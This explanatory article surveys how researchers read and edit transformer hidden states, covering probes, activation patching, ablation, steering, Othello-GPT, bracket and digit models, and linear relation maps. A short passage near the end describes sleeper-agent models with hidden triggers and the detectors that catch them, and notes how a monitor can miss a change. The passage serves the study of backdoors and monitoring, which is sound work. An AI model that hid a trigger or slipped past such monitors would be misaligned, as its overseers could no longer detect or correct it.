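# Whether concepts and relations in a transformer's hidden states can be both measured and changed

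## How hidden states are read and how they are edited

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it computes many long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which a person cannot interpret just by looking at them. Researchers read hidden states, usually by training a small classifier to recover some fact about the text, such as whether a word is a verb. They also edit hidden states by overwriting or adding to their values in the middle of a computation and checking what happens to the output. A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Papers that report both a reading and an edit do not always read and edit the same thing.

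### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool that lets laypeople run experiments of this kind, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token starts out as a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and a stack of layers updates it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

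h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the sum halfway through that layer, after the attention output is added. Each layer adds to a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 hidden states, and an experimenter has to choose which to read and which to edit.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, uses the weights to mix transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. Heads cannot use later positions, so in "The Colosseum is in" the hidden state at "Colosseum" contains no information about the words after it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands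 the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to its original size. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

### Concepts and relations

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts. Examples include past tense, the colour red and the truth of a statement. The definition allows concepts that have no human name, but most experiments study named ones because researchers need labels to train a probe.

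A relation links two or more items, such as Paris and France in "Paris is the capital of France" or Jose and Berlin in "Jose lives in Berlin". Past tense can be encoded in the hidden state of a single token, but a relation could be encoded in several ways. The state at "Berlin" might contain a marker that points to Jose, or an attention head might put heavy weight on one of the two tokens from the other. The two vectors might have a regular geometric arrangement, or a fixed linear map might turn the subject's vector into the attribute's. In the bracket string ([{}]), the nesting depth after each character is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, one number per position, whereas the fact that the last bracket closes the first involves two positions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) therefore read depth from the residual stream and the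 matching opener from attention weights.

### Readouts

The most common way to read a hidden state is with a linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states from one layer and one token position across many labelled texts, then fits weights w and a constant c so that w·h + c predicts the label from the hidden state h. If the probe beats chance on held-out texts, the concept is readable at that layer and position. Researchers keep the probe simple because a flexible one may compute the label itself.

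Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can succeed by memorising. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The control also changed which layer looked better, because linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than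 on its second but 5.4 points less selective.

Control tasks attribute everything a probe learns about the random labels to the probe itself, on the assumption that the hidden states cannot contain those labels. This assumption is questionable because each random label is a function of the word, and hidden states do encode the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on such a control, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Researchers still use the idea, adapted to the confound that concerns them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control to test whether probes on a model's written-out reasoning merely detected how far along the reasoning a state came from. The control shuffled labels among states at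 the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers still beat it.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate hidden state, logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ, to rank the vocabulary as if the computation had stopped at layer ℓ. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Barez and colleagues point out that middle layers may hold information in a format that W_U does not fit. A meaningless ranking is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Even a meaningful ranking only measures the state and does not show the effect of editing it.

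Researchers measure representational similarity across many hidden states at once. They run a set of inputs through a model, compute how similar each pair of hidden states is, and compare the resulting table with one from another layer, another model or a theory of how the items should be arranged. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for the match. Because the method compares arrangements, rotating all the vectors together leaves the score unchanged, which is useful for comparing two models with different internal axes. However, the score doesn't identify a direction in the hidden state to edit.

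### Edits

Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its internal values. The corrupt run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the corrupt prompt again, with one chosen piece overwritten by its stored clean value. The usual measure of the output is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and recovery puts it on a common scale:

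R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run, then R = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means it completely restored the clean behaviour. R can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Barez and colleagues warn that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupt outputs are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

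Recovery always depends on the difference between two particular prompts, so patching cannot reveal anything they share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two comparisons. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching between the English sentence and its Italian translation finds where it stores the language. The method of corruption also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's token vectors gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in another subject.

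Copying clean values into the corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A does no visible harm. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then make up for part of the loss, about 70% in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

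A high R can also be trivial. The next-token prediction depends only on the last token's hidden state after the final layer, so patching that state always gives R = 1. A patch can also succeed through a route the model does not normally use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to examples not used to find it.

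Ablation removes a component's contribution or a single direction from the hidden state. An experimenter can ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, and can delete a direction w from the hidden state h by projection, h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used projection to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They fitted a linear probe to the final hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, deleted the directions it relied on, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, and as a control they deleted the same number of random directions.

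Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2%, up slightly from 94.0%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample. For grammatical dependency labels, the procedure deleted 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so deleting that many directions of any kind would have caused most of the drop. Phrase boundaries did have a small effect when BERT had to predict masked words: deleting the information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control.

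Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength of the edit. The vector v may be a probe's weight vector, or the average hidden state over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. Adding any large enough vector will change the output in some way, so the control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same place. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, counts a direction as causal only if its effect on the answer falls outside the range that such random vectors produce.

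### A hidden state with two coordinates

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (a, b). In all the data, both are +1 or both are −1, and the output is 2a.

A probe on b predicts the sign of the output perfectly. No control task can reveal a flaw in the probe, because b does contain this information. A clean run has state (+1, +1) and output 2, and a corrupt run has state (−1, −1) and output −2. Patching the clean b into the corrupt run gives (−1, +1). The output stays at −2, so R = (−2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0. Patching the clean a instead gives (+1, −1), the output becomes 2, and R = 1. In the opposite direction, putting the corrupt a into the clean run drops the output to −2, while putting in the corrupt b leaves it at 2. So a is sufficient and necessary, and b is neither. More data of the same kind would never have revealed this, since a and b agree in all of it, but patching does because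 it creates a state in which they differ.

A probe can read the property equally well from either coordinate, so the usual fitting methods, which favour small weights, split the weight evenly between them. The probe's direction is then (1, 1)/√2. Steering along it by α still changes the output, but by about 1.41α rather than the 2α that a push of the same length along a alone would give, because half of the vector's squared length lies on a coordinate that does not affect the output. Amnesic probing would delete both coordinates and leave an output of 0 for every input. This would correctly show that the model uses the property, but not which copy it uses.

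### Where readings and edits part

Any concept, at any one place in the model, falls into one of four cells.

| | Causally used | Not causally used |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Coordinate a: reading and edit agree | Coordinate b: information present, no effect on the output |
| Not readable | The information has a form that the readout misses | No evidence of the concept at this place |

The lower left cell occurs if a and b instead vary independently and the output is their product. The average state is then (0, 0) whether the product is +1 or −1, and no linear score separates the two kinds of state better than chance, yet patching b still flips the output. "Not readable" therefore always means not readable by the readout in question. The lower right cell rests on the weakest evidence, since a better readout or a joint edit of several places could overturn it. Barez and colleagues similarly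 note that unchanged behaviour after ablation does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may have used a second copy.

Often a concept can be read at one token or layer but edited only at another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. Its tokens are patches of the image, plus one summary token from which the model takes its answer. In the middle layers, a probe on the summary token gave the count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that token had no effect. In the same layers, patching a single object's token could flip the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count much less accurately from object tokens. By the final layers, probes on object tokens also exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer had any effect. The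 middle-layer patches were also imprecise. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupt image had one, patching that one object's token changed the answer to 2 and never to 3, which is consistent with the probes' lower accuracy on object tokens in those layers.

Even at the same token and layer, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for editing it. For example, if the first coordinate holds a signal plus noise and the second holds only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), and gets the signal exactly. But the concept moves only the first coordinate, so pushing the state along (1, −1) also changes the second, which is unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested for this difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion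 parameters, using truthfulness and sentiment. They built a range of directions from a noise-correcting probe to the plain difference of averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Park and colleagues that unifies the two roles through a "causal inner product", a specially chosen way of measuring angles between vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's result concerns ordinary angles, which are the ones that apply when someone adds a probe's weights to a hidden state.

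### Monitoring and correction

Someone who only wants a warning often doesn't need causal evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. A linear detector on the model's hidden states separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where chance is 50%. The detector's direction came only from contrasts such as "yes" versus "no" in answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The risk is that the correlation fails on new inputs. For example, a monitor on coordinate b won't detect a change in coordinate a alone.

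Correcting a model takes more than reading its hidden states. Xun points out that if concepts become readable in training well before they become causal, developers could have working monitors for a model that they cannot yet steer. An edit that changes the target behaviour may also change others, so Sadeghi and Becker compared their directions only at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

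## Small models whose correct internal variables are known: a board game and nested brackets

When an edit to a large language model has no effect, researchers often cannot tell whether the model does not use the variable or the probe's direction for it is wrong, because nobody can list the variables such a model should track. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers on tasks with exact rules, where a short program can compute the correct state at every token. In a model that predicts Othello moves, the direction used to read a square's state can also be used to change it almost perfectly. In two other models, one for nested brackets and one for arithmetic, probes recover some variables, but editing those variables gave no evidence that the models use them.

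### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times since a player put it down.

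In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512 numbers per hidden state on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. On new games, the top prediction of the trained model, Othello-GPT, was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

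Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the hidden state at the latest move. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, but it stayed above 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

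To edit a square, they ran the probe's training procedure on the hidden state instead of on the probe. If x is the hidden state and L is the probe's error measured against an altered board, the update is

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Several such steps change x until the probe decodes the altered board from it. The researchers applied these steps to the last token at the fourth layer and again at every later layer, because attention in the later layers would otherwise bring in information about the original board.

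The score compares the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves, and counts both missing and extra moves. Because the two lists are equally long, every wrong move counts twice, once as an extra move and once as a missing one. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. The edit reduced this to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The baseline was the unedited model, not an edit with a random vector of the same length. This matters less than it would for an ablation, because a random edit could easily spoil the predictions but would almost never produce the legal moves of one particular altered board.

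### "Mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the black and white labels, linear probes had reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

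Given whose turn it is, either set of labels can be converted into the other, so the difference comes from the geometry of the hidden state. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then c = m·t. If the hidden state has one coordinate for m and another for t, a linear probe can read m but not c, because c is the product of two coordinates, like the unreadable output in the earlier two-coordinate example. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. This also explains the 75%. On average, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73%.

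Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the model computes ownership rather than colour. This gives some independent support for the new labels.

The linear probe made the edit much simpler. The researchers added the probe's vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They also found a direction for discs flipped on the latest move, and subtracted it to undo a flip.

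| Edit | Errors, no edit | Errors, gradient edit through the nonlinear probe | Errors, linear vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

The gradient edit worked almost as well as the linear one, even though it came from a probe for black and white. Its success in 2022 was good evidence that the model uses the board, but didn't show which coordinates the model uses.

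A probe can read the board from one layer, but changing the model's predictions takes edits at several. When Nanda and colleagues edited too few layers, the predictions did not change enough. They suggest that later layers either still use information written before the edit or restore what was changed. Li and colleagues had seen something like this restoration in an example where the probe at the next layer showed the original colour again. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the more general reason that several layers may build the board while others are already using it, so editing a single layer may not be enough to control it.

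From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, using the logit lens for the moves and their probes for the board. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, that the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves, and that late in the game, when most empty squares are playable, one that needs less computation may come first.

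### Later tests of the Othello result

A simple baseline makes the original linear result look even weaker. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the state of each square from a record of who had placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring every flip. This baseline was 80% accurate at labelling squares black, white or empty, compared with 74% for Garg's linear probe on the hidden states. The nonlinear probe scored 89%, closing only 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap. The evidence that the model computes flips is therefore strongest for these relative labels.

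The linear probes also treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. A board is really a set of relations between squares and what occupies them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this into the probe. One linear map turns the hidden state into a matrix B, and the score for square s being in state c is

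score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

where r_s is a vector for the square and f_c a vector for the state. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the probe had 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes and the same 99% accuracy. Generic compression of the linear probes to about the same size gave only 85%.

Edits built from the factored probe brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues searched ten edit strengths for each test case, which favours low error counts. The plain linear directions did equally well. Since the factored probe nearly reproduces those directions, we can't tell from the edits which description is closer to how the model works. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores squares and states separately.

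An edit can also work when its direction is somewhat wrong. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on a pair of games. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a variant that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical, yet adding the ordinary game's vectors changed boards in the variant nearly as well as adding the variant's own. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers and caution that the edits may have been stronger than necessary. Another pair used the same rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares, and the similarity between directions was only 0.03, no better than chance. Fitting a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors after the same fitting.

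*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the board finding to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The finding depends more on the training data than on the model. Li and colleagues' model trained on human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe on it misclassified 9.4% of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which a championship model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. A model that used the board as its state would treat the two openings alike. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the original Othello-GPT separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish kinds of illegal move, but they left the corresponding edits to future work.

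### Nested brackets

Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. The main task, Dyck-(20,10), uses 20 types of bracket, and at most 10 can be open at once. A closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. The main score, long-distance accuracy, is how often the model gets a closing bracket right when its opener is at least 10 positions back. Long-distance accuracy was 98.2% to 100% in the base models, and above 99.8% in four harder variants with up to 40 types and a depth of 18.

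They read three variables. A linear probe on the final hidden state predicted the first, depth (the number of open brackets), with a correlation of 0.67. A probe predicted the second, distance (the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms), much less well. Its correlation was 0.35 and its R² was −0.17, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The third was the matching opening bracket, which received at least 98% of the second layer's attention in most of the models, compared with 1% to 2% if attention were spread evenly.

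Removing the depth direction from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, removing the probe's top 2 directions had no effect, while removing 2 random directions reduced accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8 directions removed, the loss was 0.015 for the probe's directions and 0.485 for random ones. With 16, the average loss was 0.316 for the probe's directions, though it varied widely, and 0.625 for random ones. Random directions presumably do more damage because they overlap with what the output layer uses, while the first few distance directions mostly do not.

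The attention link gave the opposite result. In the harder variants, masking the second layer's link to the matching opener cut long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. The random link is a weak placebo because almost all the attention was already on the opener, so masking any other link removed very little. This comparison shows that the act of masking is harmless, but not that removing an equal amount of attention elsewhere would be harmless.

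Sharma and colleagues located the step at which the model retrieves the opening bracket by using activation patching. In the corrupt run, they changed the opening bracket's type so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then restored hidden states from the clean run one at a time, at five points in the computation.

| Clean state restored at the closing position | Recovery |
|---|---|
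| After the embedding | 0 |
| After first-layer attention | 0 |
| After the first-layer MLP | 0 |
| After second-layer attention | 1 |
| After the second-layer MLP | 1 |

The ones were certain in advance, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing after the second layer's attention uses information from any other position. The zeros are the real finding, because they show that the first layer had not yet moved enough information about the opening bracket to the closing position to change the answer. But the layer that does the matching can vary between training runs. One model with similar accuracy matched brackets in its first layer instead.

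The same architecture gave a similar result on English sentences from a template, where the model had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject despite up to three distracting nouns. Accuracy was at least 99.2% in all four training runs. In three of them, masking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The fourth model also used its first layer, and failed only with the link masked in both layers. Probes recovered the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, even on sentences unlike those used to fit them. A probe for the number of distracting nouns failed on such sentences, with an R² of −12.3. Sharma and colleagues count the number of distracting nouns as another variable that is readable but unused, but the probe's failure on new data is evidence about whether the variable can be read and doesn't show whether the model uses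 it.

### Does the bracket model really ignore depth and distance?

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives some evidence that the model does use the probe's directions. An attention head forms a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. The researchers projected the probe's directions into the query and key vectors of the second layer and removed them there. The share of attention on the matching opener fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. So the directions that seemed to have no effect in the final hidden state overlap with what the head uses to find the opener. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this geometry.

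That conclusion is also uncertain, because they do not report a control that removed 32 random dimensions of the queries and keys. Thirty-two dimensions is half the space, and random removals were very damaging in the residual stream. But the result does expose a problem with the first ablation. The probes read the state after the last layer, when attention has already run, so deleting depth or distance there cannot show whether the head used them earlier.

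The matching opener has a similar problem. A linear probe read its type from the final hidden state with 100% accuracy, but removing that probe's direction did far less damage than masking the attention link. The output layer receives only the final hidden state, so the information it needs must be there in some form, and the ablation evidently left enough of it behind. Researchers who tested the opener only this way might have concluded that the model does not use it either.

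### Finding a digit in another base

A third small model had a known formula to follow. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and return the digit of N at that position in base B. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. One way to evaluate the formula is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. Three models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

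Linear probes found these quantities in roughly the expected order. At the token for D, the probe for B^D had an R² of 1.00 at the earliest layer, and the probe for N/B^D reached 0.96 two layers later. The final answer was most readable near the end of the network, at the positions that produce the output. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves did much worse, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient. But the intermediate quantities were also quite readable in untrained networks, sometimes almost as readable as after training. Layers with random weights already mix the input digits in many nonlinear ways, and a regression can pick out useful combinations.

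Darade and Thorat then tested how the output positions use information from the D token. Accuracy fell to 73.08% when they blocked this route in the first two layers, and to 32.06% when they blocked it in all layers. Blocking it only in the last six layers had almost no effect. The route mattered most in the second layer, before the quotient was most readable.

Blocking a route can show that it matters, but not what information it carries. To find that out, they ran a second prompt, the donor, and used its keys and values to replace those that the output positions read from the D token in the original run. (A value is the content that a position passes on through attention.) They changed nothing else. Suppose the original prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, with the answer 15, and the donor differs only in that N = 100. If the D token passes on N/B^D, the patch changes the quotient from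 about 15.9 to 6.25, and the answer should become 6.

Patches from donors with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. When only D differed, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions used D from that token, not the quotient that a probe could read there. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task alone, and found that about 20% of the links were enough for 93.40% accuracy. In these reduced models, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes.

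### When the readable variable is the one in use

It is hard to predict legal moves in Othello without tracking the board. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, which is what Othello-GPT's error count measures. Bracket depth has no such connection to long-distance accuracy, because the correct type of closing bracket depends on its opener, not on how many other brackets are open. Depth matters for other predictions, such as whether the string may end, which requires a depth of 0, or whether another bracket may open, which requires a depth below the limit. Testing those predictions would be a fairer way to find out whether the model uses depth.

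Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not always identify the variables in use. Training made the Othello board far more readable, but the comparison would have failed on the number-base task. There, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score for B^D and a perfect score, yet the donor patches show that the output positions do not take B^D from the token where it is so readable.

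The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of edit. The Othello edits and the donor patches should each produce a particular new answer, which is unlikely to happen by accident. An ablation is only expected to do damage, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the placebo. An ablation can also miss a variable that the model uses, if the edit comes too late or leaves another copy intact. Large models also have readable directions with little effect on the output, but the reason is harder to identify there because researchers have no program that computes the correct state.

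Finally, the Othello edits changed the hidden states from which the model predicts the next move, in most or all layers. Darade and Thorat found the quotient at the D token and tested only the information that the output positions take from that token. Those positions also receive N and B by other routes, so the model could still compute the quotient there.

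## Linear maps from a subject to its attribute

Factual prompts offer another way to test a readout in a general language model. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". It computes this answer from the hidden state at "Davis" through many nonlinear steps. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that for about half of the relations they tested, one matrix and one vector reproduce the result for most subjects. Inverting the same matrix gives an edit to the hidden state that makes GPT-J answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They studied relations that the model learned in training, not ones stated only in the prompt.

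### Building the map

The map, called a linear relational embedding (LRE), connects two hidden states. The subject state s is the state at the subject's last token after some intermediate layer. The object state o is the state at the prompt's last token after the final layer, and the unembedding turns o into the answer. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the layers in between define a function F such that o = F(s).

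F is nonlinear, but close to any one subject state s_i a linear function approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i)

J_i is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each coordinate of o for a small change in each coordinate of s. If the model handles the relation linearly, J_i should be nearly the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight subjects:

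W = mean of J_i

b = mean of F(s_i) − J_i s_i

Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven facts as worked examples, so that the model would answer in the intended way. W is computed from the model's derivatives, so unlike a probe, it needs no training.

The full map is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

where β is a scale factor, set to 2.25 for GPT-J. It is needed because W underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another. For the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states inside the model, so that W can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong.

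### From trumpet to guitar

The first test, faithfulness, measures how often the top token decoded from LRE(s) matches the model's top prediction for a new subject. It doesn't measure whether that prediction is true, though Hernandez and colleagues only used facts that the model got right.

The second test, causality, uses the map backwards. Let s and o be the states for Miles Davis, and s′ and o′ the states for Cat Stevens, whose instrument the model gives as the guitar. If the map holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

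o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for the difference between the subjects gives the edit:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudoinverse, used in place of an inverse because W can't be safely inverted. The experimenter runs "Miles Davis plays the", adds Δs to the state at "Davis", and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. In one example, GPT-J's continuation changed from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band".

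This is unusually direct evidence that a readout captures something the model uses, because the same matrix W gives both the reading and the edit. Like the Othello edits, this edit has to produce one particular new answer.

The readout supplies the direction of the edit, but the edit's strength and layer were chosen partly by how well the edits worked. Strictly inverting the map would mean dividing Δs by β, but Hernandez and colleagues left this step out because larger edits worked better. They also chose the layer and the rank of W† separately for each relation to maximise causality.

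An edit could also succeed trivially by writing the answer into the subject's position, where later layers can copy it. To check this, the researchers replaced s with o′ itself, or with the unembedding vector for the new answer. Neither worked as well as the LRE edit. Replacing s with the real Cat Stevens state s′ gives an upper bound, and the LRE edit came close to it at every layer on the relations they plotted. Like Li and colleagues with Othello, they did not compare the edit with a random vector of equal length. This omission matters most for relations with only two possible answers, such as the gender associated with a name.

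### Results for 47 relations

The dataset had 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense ones (the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic ones (the past tense of a verb) and 7 that capture biases (the gender associated with an occupation). Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of them, and Hernandez and colleagues count 48% as having robust maps. On average, faithfulness was 0.59 and causality 0.81. The scores for individual relations varied widely:

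| Relation in GPT-J | Layer | Rank of W† | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 11 | 182 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Capital of a country | 3 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Sport a professional plays | 6 | 117 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Instrument a person plays | 9 | 198 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country a city is in | 2 | 115 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Constellation of a star | 8 | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
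| Headquarters of a company | 6 | 126 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| CEO of a company | 6 | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6% faithfulness on company CEOs at any layer, even though GPT-J had named all the CEOs in the test correctly. The relations with the lowest scores were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Even these low scores may be too high, because a match on the first token counts as a success, and only 40% of the mothers' names in the dataset have a first token that no other mother's name shares.

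Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. One likely reason is that b cancels out of the edit, so an error in b can make the map's predictions wrong without affecting the edit. The edit also starts from o′, which the model has already computed for another subject, whereas the map computes its prediction from s alone.

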